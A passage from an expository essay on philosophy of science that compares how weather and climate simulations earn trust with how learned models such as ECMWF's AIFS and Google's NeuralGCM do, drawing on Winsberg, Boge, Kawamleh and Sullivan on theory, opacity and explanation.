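# Which lessons from computer simulation carry over to trusting learned models

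## How computer simulations earn trust, and what a learned model is

A computer simulation is a program that computes, step by step, an approximate solution of equations from a scientific theory. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists wrote the first ones just after the Second World War, and astronomers, engineers, epidemiologists and climate scientists now rely on them. Nobody can follow every operation in a large simulation, so users have had to find other reasons to believe its output. Philosophers use Eric Winsberg's term "sanctioning" for the whole process by which scientists come to accept simulation results. In *Sanctioning Models* (1999), he argued that getting from a theory to concrete results takes a long chain of inferences, and that this chain needs its own justification even when the evidence for the theory is good.

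A learned model is a program built around a flexible mathematical function, usually a neural network, with a very large number of adjustable values. A fitting procedure sets those values so that the outputs match a large set of examples. Chatbots and some of the best weather forecasting systems are learned models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both a simulation, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and a neural network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). New versions of both went live on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). Both systems predict the same atmosphere, and forecasters can score them against the same observations, so comparing them is a good way to find out which reasons for trust depend on physics.

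### From equations to a forecast

A model's target is the part of the world it describes or predicts. For a weather simulation, the target is the atmosphere, and the theory is the physics of moving, heated, rotating air. Its laws are differential equations, which relate how fast temperature, pressure or wind changes at a point to the values around that point. Nobody can solve them with pen and paper except in very simple cases.

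Programmers therefore lay a grid over the atmosphere, cut time into steps, and replace each differential equation with a rule for getting from one step to the next. The simplest ingredient is the carrying of heat by the wind. If a wind of speed u blows along a line x and nothing else happens, the temperature T obeys

∂T/∂t = −u ∂T/∂x

On a grid with points Δx apart and time steps of length Δt, one possible replacement is

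new T = T − (u Δt / Δx) × (T − T at the upwind neighbour)

Suppose the wind blows at 10 metres per second, the points lie 100 km apart, each time step lasts ten minutes, and the air at the next point upwind is 2 degrees colder. The temperature at the point then falls by 0.12 degrees in one step. The program does this calculation at every point and for every quantity, then repeats the process from the new values. A ten-day forecast takes 1,440 steps.

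The output only approximates what the original equations imply. *From Hierarchical to Network-like Integration* (Küppers and Lenhard, 2006) explains that the two sets of equations become identical as the grid becomes infinitely fine, but no computer can handle such a grid. Small errors also pass from each step into the next and may grow until the calculation becomes unstable. With the rule above, that happens when the air crosses more than one grid cell in a single step.

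Norman Phillips, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made the method famous in 1955 with a simulation of the whole atmosphere's circulation. He used six equations, two vertical layers and grid cells of more than 200,000 square kilometres each. He began with still air at a uniform temperature, then added the sun's heat and the Earth's rotation. The flow settled into stable patterns, including the surface westerlies that sailors had used for centuries to cross the Atlantic. Most experts had thought such a global model infeasible. According to Küppers and Lenhard, only the match between simulated and observed flow persuaded them.

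The IFS follows the same plan on a far finer grid. ECMWF's *Detailed model description* lists 137 vertical levels and a grid spacing of about 32 km for the coarser version used in forecasts up to 46 days ahead. Even in that version, a cell covers about 1/200 of the area of one of Phillips's. Many storm clouds are still smaller than a cell. Modellers handle such processes by parameterisation, which means using a simplified rule to estimate their combined effect from the average conditions in each cell. Physics suggests the form of the rule but often leaves some of its numbers open, so modellers tune these, adjusting them until the output fits observations. The 2026 version of the IFS has a revised scheme for convection and clouds because the old one produced too much stationary heavy rain.

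A forecast also needs a starting state. ECMWF obtains it by combining recent observations with the simulation's short-range forecast, and meteorologists call the result an analysis. When they apply the same technique to past decades, they get a reanalysis, a complete reconstruction of past weather on a regular grid.

### From examples to fixed weights

The neural network in AIFS takes two descriptions of the global atmosphere, one for the present and one for six hours earlier, and returns a description for six hours ahead. It computes this output through layers of simple operations. Each operation multiplies numbers by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Before training, the weights have more or less arbitrary values, so the forecasts are useless.

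A reanalysis can supply the examples needed for training because, for any moment in the past, it holds both the state of the atmosphere and the state six hours later. *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes how ECMWF trained the previous version of AIFS on the years 1979 to 2022 of ERA5, the Centre's own reanalysis. Training also needs a loss function, which turns the difference between forecast and example into a single number. AIFS uses the mean squared error. Each region counts in proportion to its area, according to Clare's *AIFS a data driven probabilistic weather forecasting system*. The engineers chose further weights by trial so that most variables contribute about equally, but they gave vertical wind less weight because they knew ERA5's values for it were inaccurate.

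Gradient descent then lowers the loss. For each weight w, the program computes how the loss L would respond to a small change in w, and moves w a little way in the direction that reduces it:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. Take a toy model with one weight that predicts y as w times x, and one example with x = 2 and y = 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error 16. The derivative of the loss is −16, so with η = 0.05 the weight moves to 1.8, the prediction to 3.6, and the squared error drops to 5.76. More such steps bring w close to 3.

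To train AIFS, the computer took 260,000 of these steps, each on a batch of 16 examples, using a refinement of gradient descent called AdamW. In a second phase, the engineers fed the network's own forecasts back in as inputs, up to twelve times in a row, and fitted the resulting chain to real weather sequences of up to 72 hours. The two phases together took about three days on a supercomputer. The weights stay fixed after training. The current version's weights are in a 994-megabyte file that anyone can download from the page for ECMWF's *AIFS Single v2*. The earlier version produces a ten-day forecast in two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

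The choice of loss function affects the forecasts. If a forecast puts a storm in slightly the wrong place, squared error penalises it twice, once where the storm was forecast and once where it was, so blurred forecasts score better than sharp ones. Moldovan and colleagues found this effect in cloud cover. AIFS too often forecasts partial cloud cover, although real skies are mostly either clear or overcast.

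The team gave the finished network a held-out test, which measures a learned model's error on data kept back from training. They ran AIFS twice a day for all of 2023. In the Northern Hemisphere, for forecasts three to ten days ahead, it kept a given level of accuracy 12 to 24 hours longer than the IFS, a large margin in a field where progress is slow. But this comparison treated the IFS analyses as the truth. The team also scored forecasts of surface temperature, wind and rain against weather station measurements.

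The fitting procedure does not rule out physically impossible outputs. An earlier version of AIFS often forecast negative rainfall. It also forecast more convective rain than total rain, even though convective rain is part of the total. Moldovan and colleagues fixed both problems by adding a final layer that replaces negative rainfall with zero and computes convective rain as a fraction of the total.

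AIFS still depends on physics-based simulation for both its training data and its inputs. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS*, point out that learned weather models train on reanalysis and start their forecasts from the analyses of physics-based systems. In 2026, ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system, the IFS, which changed the character of its analyses and made the existing AIFS forecasts worse. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, retrained the network with five months of prototype data from the new system. That helped, but in parts of the Arctic the error in near-surface temperature, scored against the analyses, was still up to 30% higher than before the upgrade. The new IFS treats snow on sea ice differently, and five months of data were not enough for the network to reproduce the result.

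Engineers build general-purpose AI systems by the same kind of procedure, using text instead of weather data. They first train a network to predict the next fragment of a document, then train it further on human judgements and on tasks with checkable outcomes. The examples do not come from a simulation of a well-understood target.

### Verification, validation and opacity

Engineers assess a simulation through verification and validation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) gives the usual definitions. Verification means determining whether the output approximates the true solutions of the model's equations. It includes checking that the code carries out the intended algorithm (code verification) and that the algorithm's results are close enough to the true solutions (solution verification). Validation means determining whether the model represents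 its target well enough for the purpose at hand. Weather forecasters use "verification" for comparing forecasts with observations, but "forecast evaluation" is a less confusing name for this.

We could verify the heat calculation above by comparing its drop of 0.12 degrees with the equation's exact solution, or by halving the grid spacing several times and checking whether the answer converges. To validate it, we would compare the predicted drop with thermometer readings. Even if the calculation were perfect, the forecast could be wrong if the sun came out, because the equation leaves out sunlight.

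Some scientists dislike the vocabulary. In a much-cited 1994 article, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues objected that validity is a property of logical arguments, and that calling a simulation validated encourages overconfidence. The definition partly guards against this by tying validation to a purpose, since a model may be good enough for predicting tomorrow's temperature in Paris but useless for predicting next month's rain.

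Both jobs would be easier if people could follow what the program does. Paul Humphreys, another philosopher of science, coined the term epistemic opacity for this difficulty in following a program. By his definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning everything about the process that bears on whether to believe its results. He calls a process essentially opaque to people if their nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all those elements, and he places computer simulations in this class.

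The general definition is very wide. It covers even how a printer binds a book, which most people do not know, and Ramón Alvarado has complained that it says little about any particular technology. It also covers both the IFS and AIFS, so calling neural networks black boxes does not distinguish them from the simulations that scientists already trust. The two models differ in how much of the process someone can account for. A meteorologist can point to a section of the IFS code and explain which process it represents and why it has that form, but nobody can do this offhand for a given weight in AIFS. How much that matters depends on which elements count as relevant. On one view, computational reliabilism, a person may believe the output of a reliable process without following it at all.

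### Three features of simulation knowledge

Winsberg described the knowledge people gain from simulations as downward, motley and autonomous. It is downward because it starts from accepted theory and works towards the particular case. The argument for believing the IFS, for example, begins with the laws of fluid motion, which were well supported before anyone wrote the code. It is motley because the results also depend on the numerical method, the parameterisations, coding tricks, the hardware and a lot of adjustment. It is autonomous because comparison with observations cannot fully justify the results. Scientists tend to simulate where data are sparse or experiments are impossible, as with the inside of a star or the climate of the next century.

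Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss replied that models worked out on paper have all of these features too, so simulation raises no new problem for philosophy. Winsberg answered that the combination of features is new. An objection Wendy Parker made in 2013 matters more than this dispute for the comparison with learned models. She wrote that the features fit simulations in physics and neighbouring sciences but fit others poorly. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for instance, squares of two colours move around a chessboard according to simple preferences about their neighbours, and there is no established quantitative theory of society from which to derive the model. Parker also thought that Winsberg had paid too little attention to what a simulation is for, since a precise prediction has to meet stricter standards than a rough account of how a whole class of systems behaves.

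Parker's objection applies more strongly to neural networks. AIFS is as motley as any simulation, with its hand-chosen loss factors and learning rates. Its forecasts are far less autonomous, because forecasters can check them against the actual weather within ten days. It mostly lacks the downward part, the derivation from theory, though some physics reaches it through the reanalysis. Nguyen, in *Using Computer Simulations for Hypothesis-Testing and Prediction*, argues that researchers need well-confirmed theory when they use a simulation to decide between explanations, but that theory is helpful rather than necessary when they only want to predict what will happen, as deep neural networks show. The record of AIFS in 2023 supports this claim about prediction, but it has less bearing on cases where no observation will arrive in time to correct a mistake.

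### Fictions in the machinery

Knowing whether a model is built from physics or learned is not enough to decide whether to trust it, as Phillips's own program shows. The American Institute of Physics' *Arakawa's Computation Device* reports that the program's winds began to look odd after about twenty simulated days, and that by the thirtieth its results matched no weather the Earth has ever had. Phillips first suspected rounding errors, but the usual fixes for those did not work because the fault was in the grid.

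The equations of motion multiply wind speeds by differences in wind speed, and the product of two waves contains shorter waves. A wave 300 km long, multiplied by itself, yields one 150 km long. At grid points 100 km apart, the 150-km wave looks the same as a 300-km wave, an effect engineers call aliasing. Energy that should pass to a smaller scale can then return to the original wave at each time step, until the wave grows without limit and ruins the calculation.

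Yale Mintz had hired Akio Arakawa, a Japanese meteorologist, at the University of California, Los Angeles, to turn his ideas into code. Arakawa persuaded Mintz to let him solve this problem first. He looked for a way to write the grid equations that would keep total kinetic energy (the energy of the wind) and total enstrophy (which adds up the square of the air's local rotation) constant from one step to the next. If neither total can grow, no wave can grow without limit. The scheme had some basis in theory, because idealised, frictionless flow in two dimensions conserves both quantities. But the real atmosphere conserves neither, and colleagues objected to forcing on the model a law that nature does not obey. Arakawa replied that he had no attachment to constant enstrophy and used it only to make the calculation behave more realistically.

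The scheme, now known as the Arakawa operator, spread through the field. In the 1970s James Hansen's group at NASA used it to build a climate model with cells up to a thousand kilometres wide, so large that about a dozen covered the contiguous United States. The model still produced a recognisable jet stream. A program with a falsehood built into it had worked better than a more literal translation of the physics. Some fluid simulations similarly use artificial viscosity, which treats the fluid as much thicker than it is. Winsberg classes that as a fiction too, because one component is made false so that the model as a whole gives the right results.

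### Can the two jobs be kept apart?

Winsberg uses the Arakawa operator to argue that "simulation results are sanctioned all at once." If modellers choose equations partly because they cancel the grid's errors, it makes little sense to ask first whether the program solves its equations correctly and only then whether they are the right equations. He also holds that mathematicians can rarely prove that a complex nonlinear model's output lies near the true solution, but that scientists can establish that model and method together give results good enough for the intended use.

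The worry is related to the older Duhem problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem. When a prediction fails, we cannot tell from the failure alone which of the many assumptions behind it was wrong. In a simulation, the fault could lie in the physics, the grid, the tuned numbers or the code. A successful prediction is ambiguous too, since two errors may cancel. Lenhard (2007), in *Computer Simulation*, used the history of atmospheric models to argue that modellers let observed phenomena shape a model directly as they experiment with it. In *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2018), he added that parameterisation, tuning and makeshift fixes are to some extent unavoidable in complex simulations, and that they make it hard to test the parts one by one.

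Margaret Morrison thought Winsberg had overstated how entangled verification and validation are. She argued that past numerical failures do not show that numerical methods are unsound, and that engineers have developed techniques for dealing with particular kinds of error in a deliberate order. She conceded that the error from the grid is especially hard to estimate. Pronskikh (2019), in *Computer Modeling and Simulation*, likewise argues that separating verification from validation makes simulations more reliable.

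Jebeile and Ardourel, in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*, try to settle the dispute field by field. They point to formal methods, which use logic to prove that a program or design has a stated property. One of their cases is ADCIRC, a model of coastal flooding that the US Army Corps of Engineers uses to study hurricane surges. John Baugh and Alper Altuntas used an automatic analyser to confirm that meshes of the kind ADCIRC needs are properly connected, up to a set size, which took under a minute on a laptop. Such proofs don't depend on observations, so here verification stands alone. But the check doesn't show how close the computed water levels are to the exact solutions, which is the part Winsberg doubts. Formal methods are also far from universal. In a 2017 survey by Jose Padilla and colleagues, 21.2% of respondents used them to verify models, while 35.8% relied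 on systematic trial and error. Jebeile and Ardourel accept that Winsberg's description holds for a large range of models. Climate simulation is one of Winsberg's main examples, and weather simulation, which uses the same grids and parameterisations, seems to belong with it.

So the standard for judging learned models is itself mixed. Scientists trust a simulation partly because of the theory that supplied its equations. They also check the code, estimate how much error each approximation adds, and compare the output with observations not used to tune the model. They consider its past performance, whether other models agree with it, and the skill and habits of the people and institutions that built it. Neural network researchers have proposed finding out what a network's parts do as a further ground for trust, to make up for the missing theory. Any of these grounds might hold for a weather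 network but fail for a general-purpose AI system, whose target is harder to specify and whose builders may have optimised it against the tests meant to assess it.

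## What theory gives a simulation that fitting to data does not

The philosopher Florian Boge locates the difference between simulations and learned models in where the work begins. People who build a simulation start by conceptualising the target. They decide what it consists of and how its parts affect one another, write this down as equations, and compute the data that such a system would produce. People who train a neural network start by conceptualising data. They decide what the numbers going in and coming out stand for, and a fitting procedure finds a function that connects them. Nothing inside that function has to correspond to any part of the target, so anyone who wants to know how the two are related has to work it out after training. (Emily Sullivan's term for a lack of evidence about this connection is link uncertainty.)

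### A spring and a logic gate

One of Boge's examples is the damped oscillator, which obeys

d²X/dt² + γ dX/dt + ω²X = 0

For a weight hanging from a spring, X is its height above or below the resting position, ω is how fast it would bob without friction, and γ is how strongly friction slows it. The same equation can describe the concentration of a chemical or the size of a population, and γ then means something else. But once we have chosen a target, every symbol has a meaning, and we can use that meaning to work out how to find its value. Suppose the spring stretches by 10 cm when we gently hang the weight on it. Then ω is the square root of 9.8/0.1, or about 9.9 radians per second, where 9.8 is the acceleration due to gravity in m/s² and 0.1 is the stretch in metres. So by measuring the stretch with a ruler, we can predict before the weight starts bobbing that, with little friction, it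 will bob about 1.6 times a second.

Boge compares the oscillator with a small neural network that computes "exclusive or", a function that gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise gives 0. Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, describe its structure in detail. The network forms two weighted sums of the inputs, replaces any negative sum with zero, and combines the results. These weights do the job:

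h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

If both inputs are 1, then h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and the output y is 0. If only one input is 1, then h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and y is 1. But so do these:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

There are infinitely many other solutions, since we can double every number that feeds into h₁ and halve the factor that multiplies it afterwards. We couldn't measure whether the factor on h₂ should be −2 or 1, because it doesn't stand for anything. What the output means depends entirely on what we took the inputs to be, such as truth values or switches in a circuit. A reader can work out that in the first version h₂ is positive only when both inputs are 1. Boge's point still holds, because the reader adds that interpretation afterwards and the network gives the same answers without it.

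Boge calls such models instrumental in the sense of being devoid of content, because most of their elements need not mean anything for the model to predict well. An unrealistic model can still have content. Schelling's chessboard model of segregation is very unrealistic, but its coloured squares stand for people and their moves stand for moving house. Arakawa's assumption that kinetic energy stays constant was false of air, and anyone could object to it for that reason. No one can make that objection to the −2 in the network, because it need not stand for anything.

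Scientists also used models with little theoretical content long before neural networks. The Rydberg formula, which gives the wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral lines from pairs of whole numbers, was in use for some 25 years before Niels Bohr's model of the atom offered an explanation for it.

### What a meaningful parameter buys

Most obviously, theory gives a simulation parameters that people can measure separately. Termine, Ratti and Facchini discuss the SIR model of epidemics in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*. The model divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected or removed (recovered or dead). One of its parameters is the removal rate, the fraction of infected people who leave the infected group each day. If people stay infected for five days on average, the rate is about a fifth. Doctors can measure this rate by following patients in one hospital, and epidemiologists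 can then use it for a city where the epidemic has barely begun. A neural network fitted to case counts has no weight that doctors could measure this way.

Physics may also limit the values a parameter can take. Erfani (2026), in *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Weather Prediction*, gives the usual formula for the friction between a river and its bed, in which a coefficient multiplies a power of the water's speed. That coefficient can't be negative, because the bed would then push the water along, giving the river energy from nowhere. If tuning produces a negative value, the modeller knows something is wrong, however well the model fits the river gauges. A negative weight in a neural network doesn't by itself indicate an error.

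The third benefit, and the most important for prediction, is that people can use a parameter in conditions that nobody has observed. For example, the heat capacity of air is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of it by one degree, about 1,000 joules. Weather simulations use this number to calculate how much air cools as it rises and expands, which for dry air is about 9.8 degrees per kilometre. Physicists can measure heat capacity in a laboratory at whatever temperature they like, so they have good reason to use nearly the same value for an atmosphere four degrees warmer than today's, even without weather records from one.

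### Simulations have poorly grounded parameters too

Many of the numbers in a simulation lack strong support from theory. Kawamleh (2021), in *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?*, points out that neither first principles nor observations determine the parameters in cloud schemes very well, so modellers tune them. Tuning them to the present climate gives little assurance that they will suit a different one. Cloud processes, especially convection, are also the main reason climate models project different amounts of future warming. So theory is weakest in a part of the simulation where climate scientists badly need it.

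A cloud scheme contains assumptions that scientists can test separately, without waiting for the model's projections to fail. Each scheme needs a closure assumption, a supposed physical relationship between the small-scale process and the large-scale quantities that the model computes. A common one was that cumulus convection occurs only where the atmosphere is conditionally unstable, meaning that moist air will keep rising if something lifts it far enough. In 1979 Robert Thompson and colleagues published observations from the eastern Atlantic in which convection was weaker where instability was greater. According to Kawamleh, these observations lowered confidence in the projections of models that relied on the assumption.

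Boge accepts that artificial assumptions can outweigh the content of a simulation, but argues that modellers can, at least in principle, track how the parts are related and replace the unrealistic ones with better ones as computers improve. This seems right for a closure assumption. It is less convincing for a number that modellers have tuned to cancel errors elsewhere in the program, because its value no longer describes the process it is named after.

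### How physics gets into a learned weather model

The contrast also looks less sharp because learned weather models contain far more physics than one would expect from the "exclusive or" network. Much of it comes from the reanalysis data they train on, which are partly the output of a physics-based model. Shipway, Bain and colleagues (2026), in *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate*, remark that most learned weather models are therefore already an indirect blend of physics and data science. A learned model may also pick up the physics-based model's errors.

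Some researchers are trying to train networks on observations alone. Shipway and colleagues list the obstacles: coverage is sparse, instruments differ in accuracy, and the full state of the atmosphere is hard to recover without a physical model. Forecasts would also become more vulnerable to interruptions or changes in the observing network. If these networks come to match networks trained on reanalysis, that will be good evidence that forecasting does not need the physics in reanalysis.

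Theory also enters learned models through the choice of variables. The standard equations of atmospheric motion, called the primitive equations, describe wind in three directions, temperature, moisture and the height of surfaces of equal pressure. Learned models mostly predict these quantities. They also copy the simulation's way of stepping through time. Erfani traces this method to Vilhelm Bjerknes, who proposed in 1904 that anyone with an accurate picture of the present atmosphere could use physical laws to calculate its future. Erfani argues that a data scientist who saw the same numbers without labels would more likely treat the task as predicting the next frames of a video from a long run of earlier ones.

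Learned models can miss relations between variables that a simulation enforces. The primitive equations do not directly specify how vertical wind and the heights of pressure surfaces change over time, so a simulation calculates them at each step from the other variables. Learned models typically predict all the variables at once, and nothing forces the predictions to satisfy the equations that link them. Some early AIFS forecasts were inconsistent in a similar way, predicting more convective rain than total rain, even though the total includes convective rain.

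### Is any machine learning free of theory?

Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, treats Boge's contrast as one of several claims that machine learning needs less theory than other methods, and rejects them all. Learning from data is a form of induction, and philosophers have known since David Hume that observations alone never justify a general conclusion. Andrews finds a mathematical counterpart in the "no free lunch" theorems, which show, roughly, that no learning algorithm predicts unseen cases better than any other when averaged equally over every possible world. An algorithm that does well in our world must therefore come with assumptions that suit that world.

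On this account, scientists use theory when they formulate the problem, collect and prepare the data, design and train the network, and decide what counts as success. One of Andrews's cases is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its inputs include the protein's sequence, related sequences that carry information about evolution, and the known structures of similar proteins.

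Termine and colleagues agree that AlphaFold is full of theory, but deny that learned models need to be. By theory they mean knowledge of the scientific field, including its vocabulary and background assumptions. They call a step in building a model "theory-indifferent" if people can carry it out without such knowledge. For example, an engineer who has trained a network to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans could retrain it to find arthritis in knee scans without learning anything about knees. By contrast, nobody could write down the SIR equations while knowing nothing about infection. Termine and colleagues grant that the specialists who prepared the scans used theory, and that some of it ends up in the trained network. They call this "theory-infection", because the people who train the network don't have to use that theory themselves. They also agree with their opponents that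 scientists need theory to use the finished model.

Andrews and Termine and colleagues disagree less than they seem to. The assumptions that the no free lunch theorems require can be very general, such as that similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. Andrews is right that this is an assumption, and Termine and colleagues are right that it isn't knowledge about knees. How the theory constrains the output matters more for trust. A conservation law in a simulation's equations holds, up to numerical error, in every state the program can reach. If the law only shaped a network's training examples, its outputs follow the law only to the extent that fitting reproduced it, and a test on similar examples can't show whether they will follow it on different ones.

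### Clouds without cloud physics

Kawamleh argues that this weakness has already appeared in climate modelling. Her main case is a 2018 experiment by Stephan Rasp, Michael Pritchard and Pierre Gentine. They started with a climate model that runs a small, detailed cloud simulation inside every column of its grid, which is accurate but takes a lot of computing. They trained a nine-layer neural network on about 140 million samples of the model's output, then used the network in a climate model in place of the usual cloud scheme. The combined model ran stably for years, reproduced the average climate and conserved energy well. It also worked when they warmed the sea surface by up to three degrees, but at four degrees the tropical rain belt washed out and unrealistic patterns appeared. Kawamleh also lists three other machine-learning studies in which the models failed to generalise. Two used random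 forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and the third trained neural networks on simple chaotic equations instead of clouds.

Her explanation is that the networks represent no physical process, directly or indirectly. They reproduced the relation between inputs and outputs in one data set without capturing what causes it. Scientists therefore cannot improve the account of the process or test it against observations, as they can with ordinary cloud schemes. They can only check how well the output fits. A good fit is weak evidence when the fitting procedure was designed to produce it, and it is weaker still here because modellers had already tuned the cloud simulation that supplied the examples.

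Using physical theory to choose a learned model's inputs can make it more accurate in conditions outside its training data. *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (2020) reports a test that replaced one input, specific humidity (the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air), with relative humidity (the vapour as a share of the maximum the air can hold). That maximum rises by about 7% per degree, so in a climate four degrees warmer a network can receive specific humidities well above any in its training data, while relative humidity stays in much the same range. Together with a similar rescaling of the outputs, the change made the network's predictions for the warmer climate much better, though some errors remained because convection reaches higher in warmer air. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021), researchers rescaled all the inputs, and the networks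 then generalised better almost everywhere on the globe.

Like Rasp's, these networks don't represent convection, so its absence can't fully explain the failures. Yet the researchers used some knowledge of thermodynamics to find the remedy. The results therefore support a weaker version of Kawamleh's claim, that theory is needed somewhere but using it to choose the variables may be enough. *CERA* (2025) describes a method in which the network finds features that stay stable as the climate changes, without hand-picked variables. The method still needs input data from the warmer climate, which its developers suggest taking from climate simulations or creating by adding the expected warming to observations.

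### Keeping the equations and learning the rest

Another option is to leave the well-understood physics alone and train a network only for what the grid can't resolve. Shipway and colleagues use "hybrid" for models that embed machine learning in a physics-based system in this way. The best-known example is NeuralGCM, from Google Research. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, write it as

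∂X/∂t = Φ(X) + Ψ(X)

where X is the state of the atmosphere. Φ stands for the primitive equations, complete with physical constants such as the heat capacity of air. Ψ is a neural network that estimates the effects of clouds, radiation, rain and small-scale motion. It works on one vertical column of air at a time, using the same weights everywhere, and leaves it to the equations to carry heat and moisture from one column to the next.

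Builders of earlier hybrids usually trained the network separately and then inserted it into a simulation, which could make the simulation unstable. Kochkov and colleagues wrote the equation solver so that they could train the network by gradient descent while it ran with the solver. The program runs a forecast, compares it with ERA5, and traces the error back through hundreds of time steps to each weight. During training they lengthened the forecasts from six hours to as much as five days.

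NeuralGCM's equations seem to preserve some of the physics that purely learned models lose. Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow almost along lines of equal pressure because the pressure force and the effect of the Earth's rotation nearly cancel, a state called geostrophic balance. In GraphCast, a fully learned model from Google DeepMind, the error in this balance grows as the forecast goes on. In NeuralGCM it grows slightly for a few days and then levels off, though ECMWF's simulation is still a little closer to ERA5. Kochkov and colleagues also trained versions of GraphCast and NeuralGCM on data up to 2017 and tested them on the next five years. GraphCast's errors tended to increase with distance from the training period, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. The two models also differ in training and resolution, so the equations may not fully explain these results.

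NeuralGCM does not recover everything that theory gives a conventional simulation. Its network outputs the net change of moisture in a column, so the original version gives precipitation minus evaporation and can't separate the two. Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2024), in *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations*, trained a later version on satellite measurements of rain, and it simulated rainfall better than ERA5 does. No one can yet divide the learned part into radiation, convection and drag. That part also compensates for the numerical errors of the equation solver, so physics and numerical correction are as hard to separate here as Winsberg thought they were in ordinary simulations.

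Long runs can also become unstable. Only 22 of 37 attempts to simulate forty years, with observed sea temperatures as input, stayed stable to the end. Later users have kept runs stable by fixing the global average surface pressure, a constraint they had to impose by hand. It is physically justified because that pressure reflects the total weight of the air, which hardly changes.

When Kochkov and colleagues raised sea surface temperatures by one or two degrees, NeuralGCM showed several of the responses climate scientists expect, but at four degrees it did not. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a later version and several runs for each amount of warming. Global average temperature and rainfall responded much as they do in physics-based models, even at four degrees, but the circulation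 of the stratosphere and warming high in the atmosphere still differed from those models. They compared the results with other simulations because no observations of such a climate exist.

A hybrid is possible only where scientists already have equations worth keeping. Oceanographers have such equations, and *New Wine in an Old Bottle* (2026) applies the same approach to a three-dimensional model of ocean currents, temperature and salinity. Nobody has comparable equations for the range of tasks people give a general-purpose AI system.

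Even with the equations in place, a user can only test the effects of quantities that the model includes. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) notes that NeuralGCM has no input for greenhouse gases or aerosols. This is why the warming experiments had to start from a warmer sea. A modeller can double the carbon dioxide in a conventional climate simulation. Any effect that carbon dioxide had on the weather in NeuralGCM's training data is spread across the weights, so a modeller has no carbon dioxide value to change. Kochkov and colleagues suggest that a physics-based calculation of radiation could replace that part of the network.

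## Whether an opaque model can explain the thing it predicts

A meteorologist who can't find carbon dioxide anywhere in a network's weights can't easily use that network to explain what carbon dioxide does to the weather. But Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people can learn why something happens from a model whose workings they can't follow, provided they have enough evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. When understanding fails, she blames link uncertainty, the lack of that evidence.

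### Coins on a board

Her argument starts from Schelling's model of segregation, which hardly needs a computer. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a board and left some squares empty. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, the player moves it to the nearest empty square. A coin with eight neighbours therefore moves if six of them are of the other kind (75%) but stays if only five are (62.5%). The player repeats this until no coin has to move. The rule allows coins to remain in a local minority, yet the board ends up divided into blocks of one kind. Schelling wanted to know whether personal preferences could segregate a neighbourhood without any institutional racism, and the model showed that they could.

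Sullivan separates three questions about Schelling's model: how the program works, how segregation could come about, and why real cities are segregated. Only the first requires knowledge of the code. Programmers have written the model in many ways, and the explanation of how segregation could arise is the same in all of them. She makes the same point about factorials. One program computes 7! by calling itself to get 6!, then 5!, and so on, while another keeps a running product. Both give 5,040, and a climate scientist whose model needs factorials doesn't have to know which method it uses.

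She accepts that we can know too little about a model to explain anything with it. This would be true of Schelling's model if we knew only that scattered dots go in and clustered dots come out, because we wouldn't know that a preference about neighbours drives the moves.

We need evidence from outside Schelling's model to explain why real cities are segregated. When Schelling published it, nobody had shown that preferences about neighbors' race governed where people moved. If researchers had found that institutional racism accounted for all segregation, the model would have explained none of it, even with the same code. William Clark did not test the model against data on real residents until two decades later, and he found limited support. His results reduced the link uncertainty but added nothing to our understanding of how the program runs.

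The last step is to show that neural networks are not completely opaque, since complete opacity would rule out explanation. Engineers know how they trained the network, what its inputs and outputs stand for, and how well it does on new cases. They can also draw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output. Such a map can reveal, for instance, that a network for telling dogs from wolves relies on snow in the background. Sullivan thinks that, with this general knowledge, the remaining opacity is comparable to not knowing how a program computes factorials.

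### Three networks, equally opaque

She supports the claim with three networks that are about equally hard to follow. One classifies photographs of skin as melanoma or healthy moles, and its developers reported in 2017 that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, and they use appearance to decide whether to take a biopsy. So there is little link uncertainty, and a doctor can use the network to help explain to a patient why a mole needs attention. This holds only for skin like that in the training photographs, which was mostly white.

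The evidence linking a network called Deep Patient to the diseases it predicts is weaker. Researchers at Mount Sinai hospital in New York trained it on the medical records of about 700,000 people and tested it on 76,214 of them for 78 conditions, including schizophrenia. It raised predictive accuracy by 15%, but it did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. The researchers suspected the reason was that doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests is a poor indicator of who has it. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. Clinical trials or long-term studies of patients could establish which of its patterns relate to disease.

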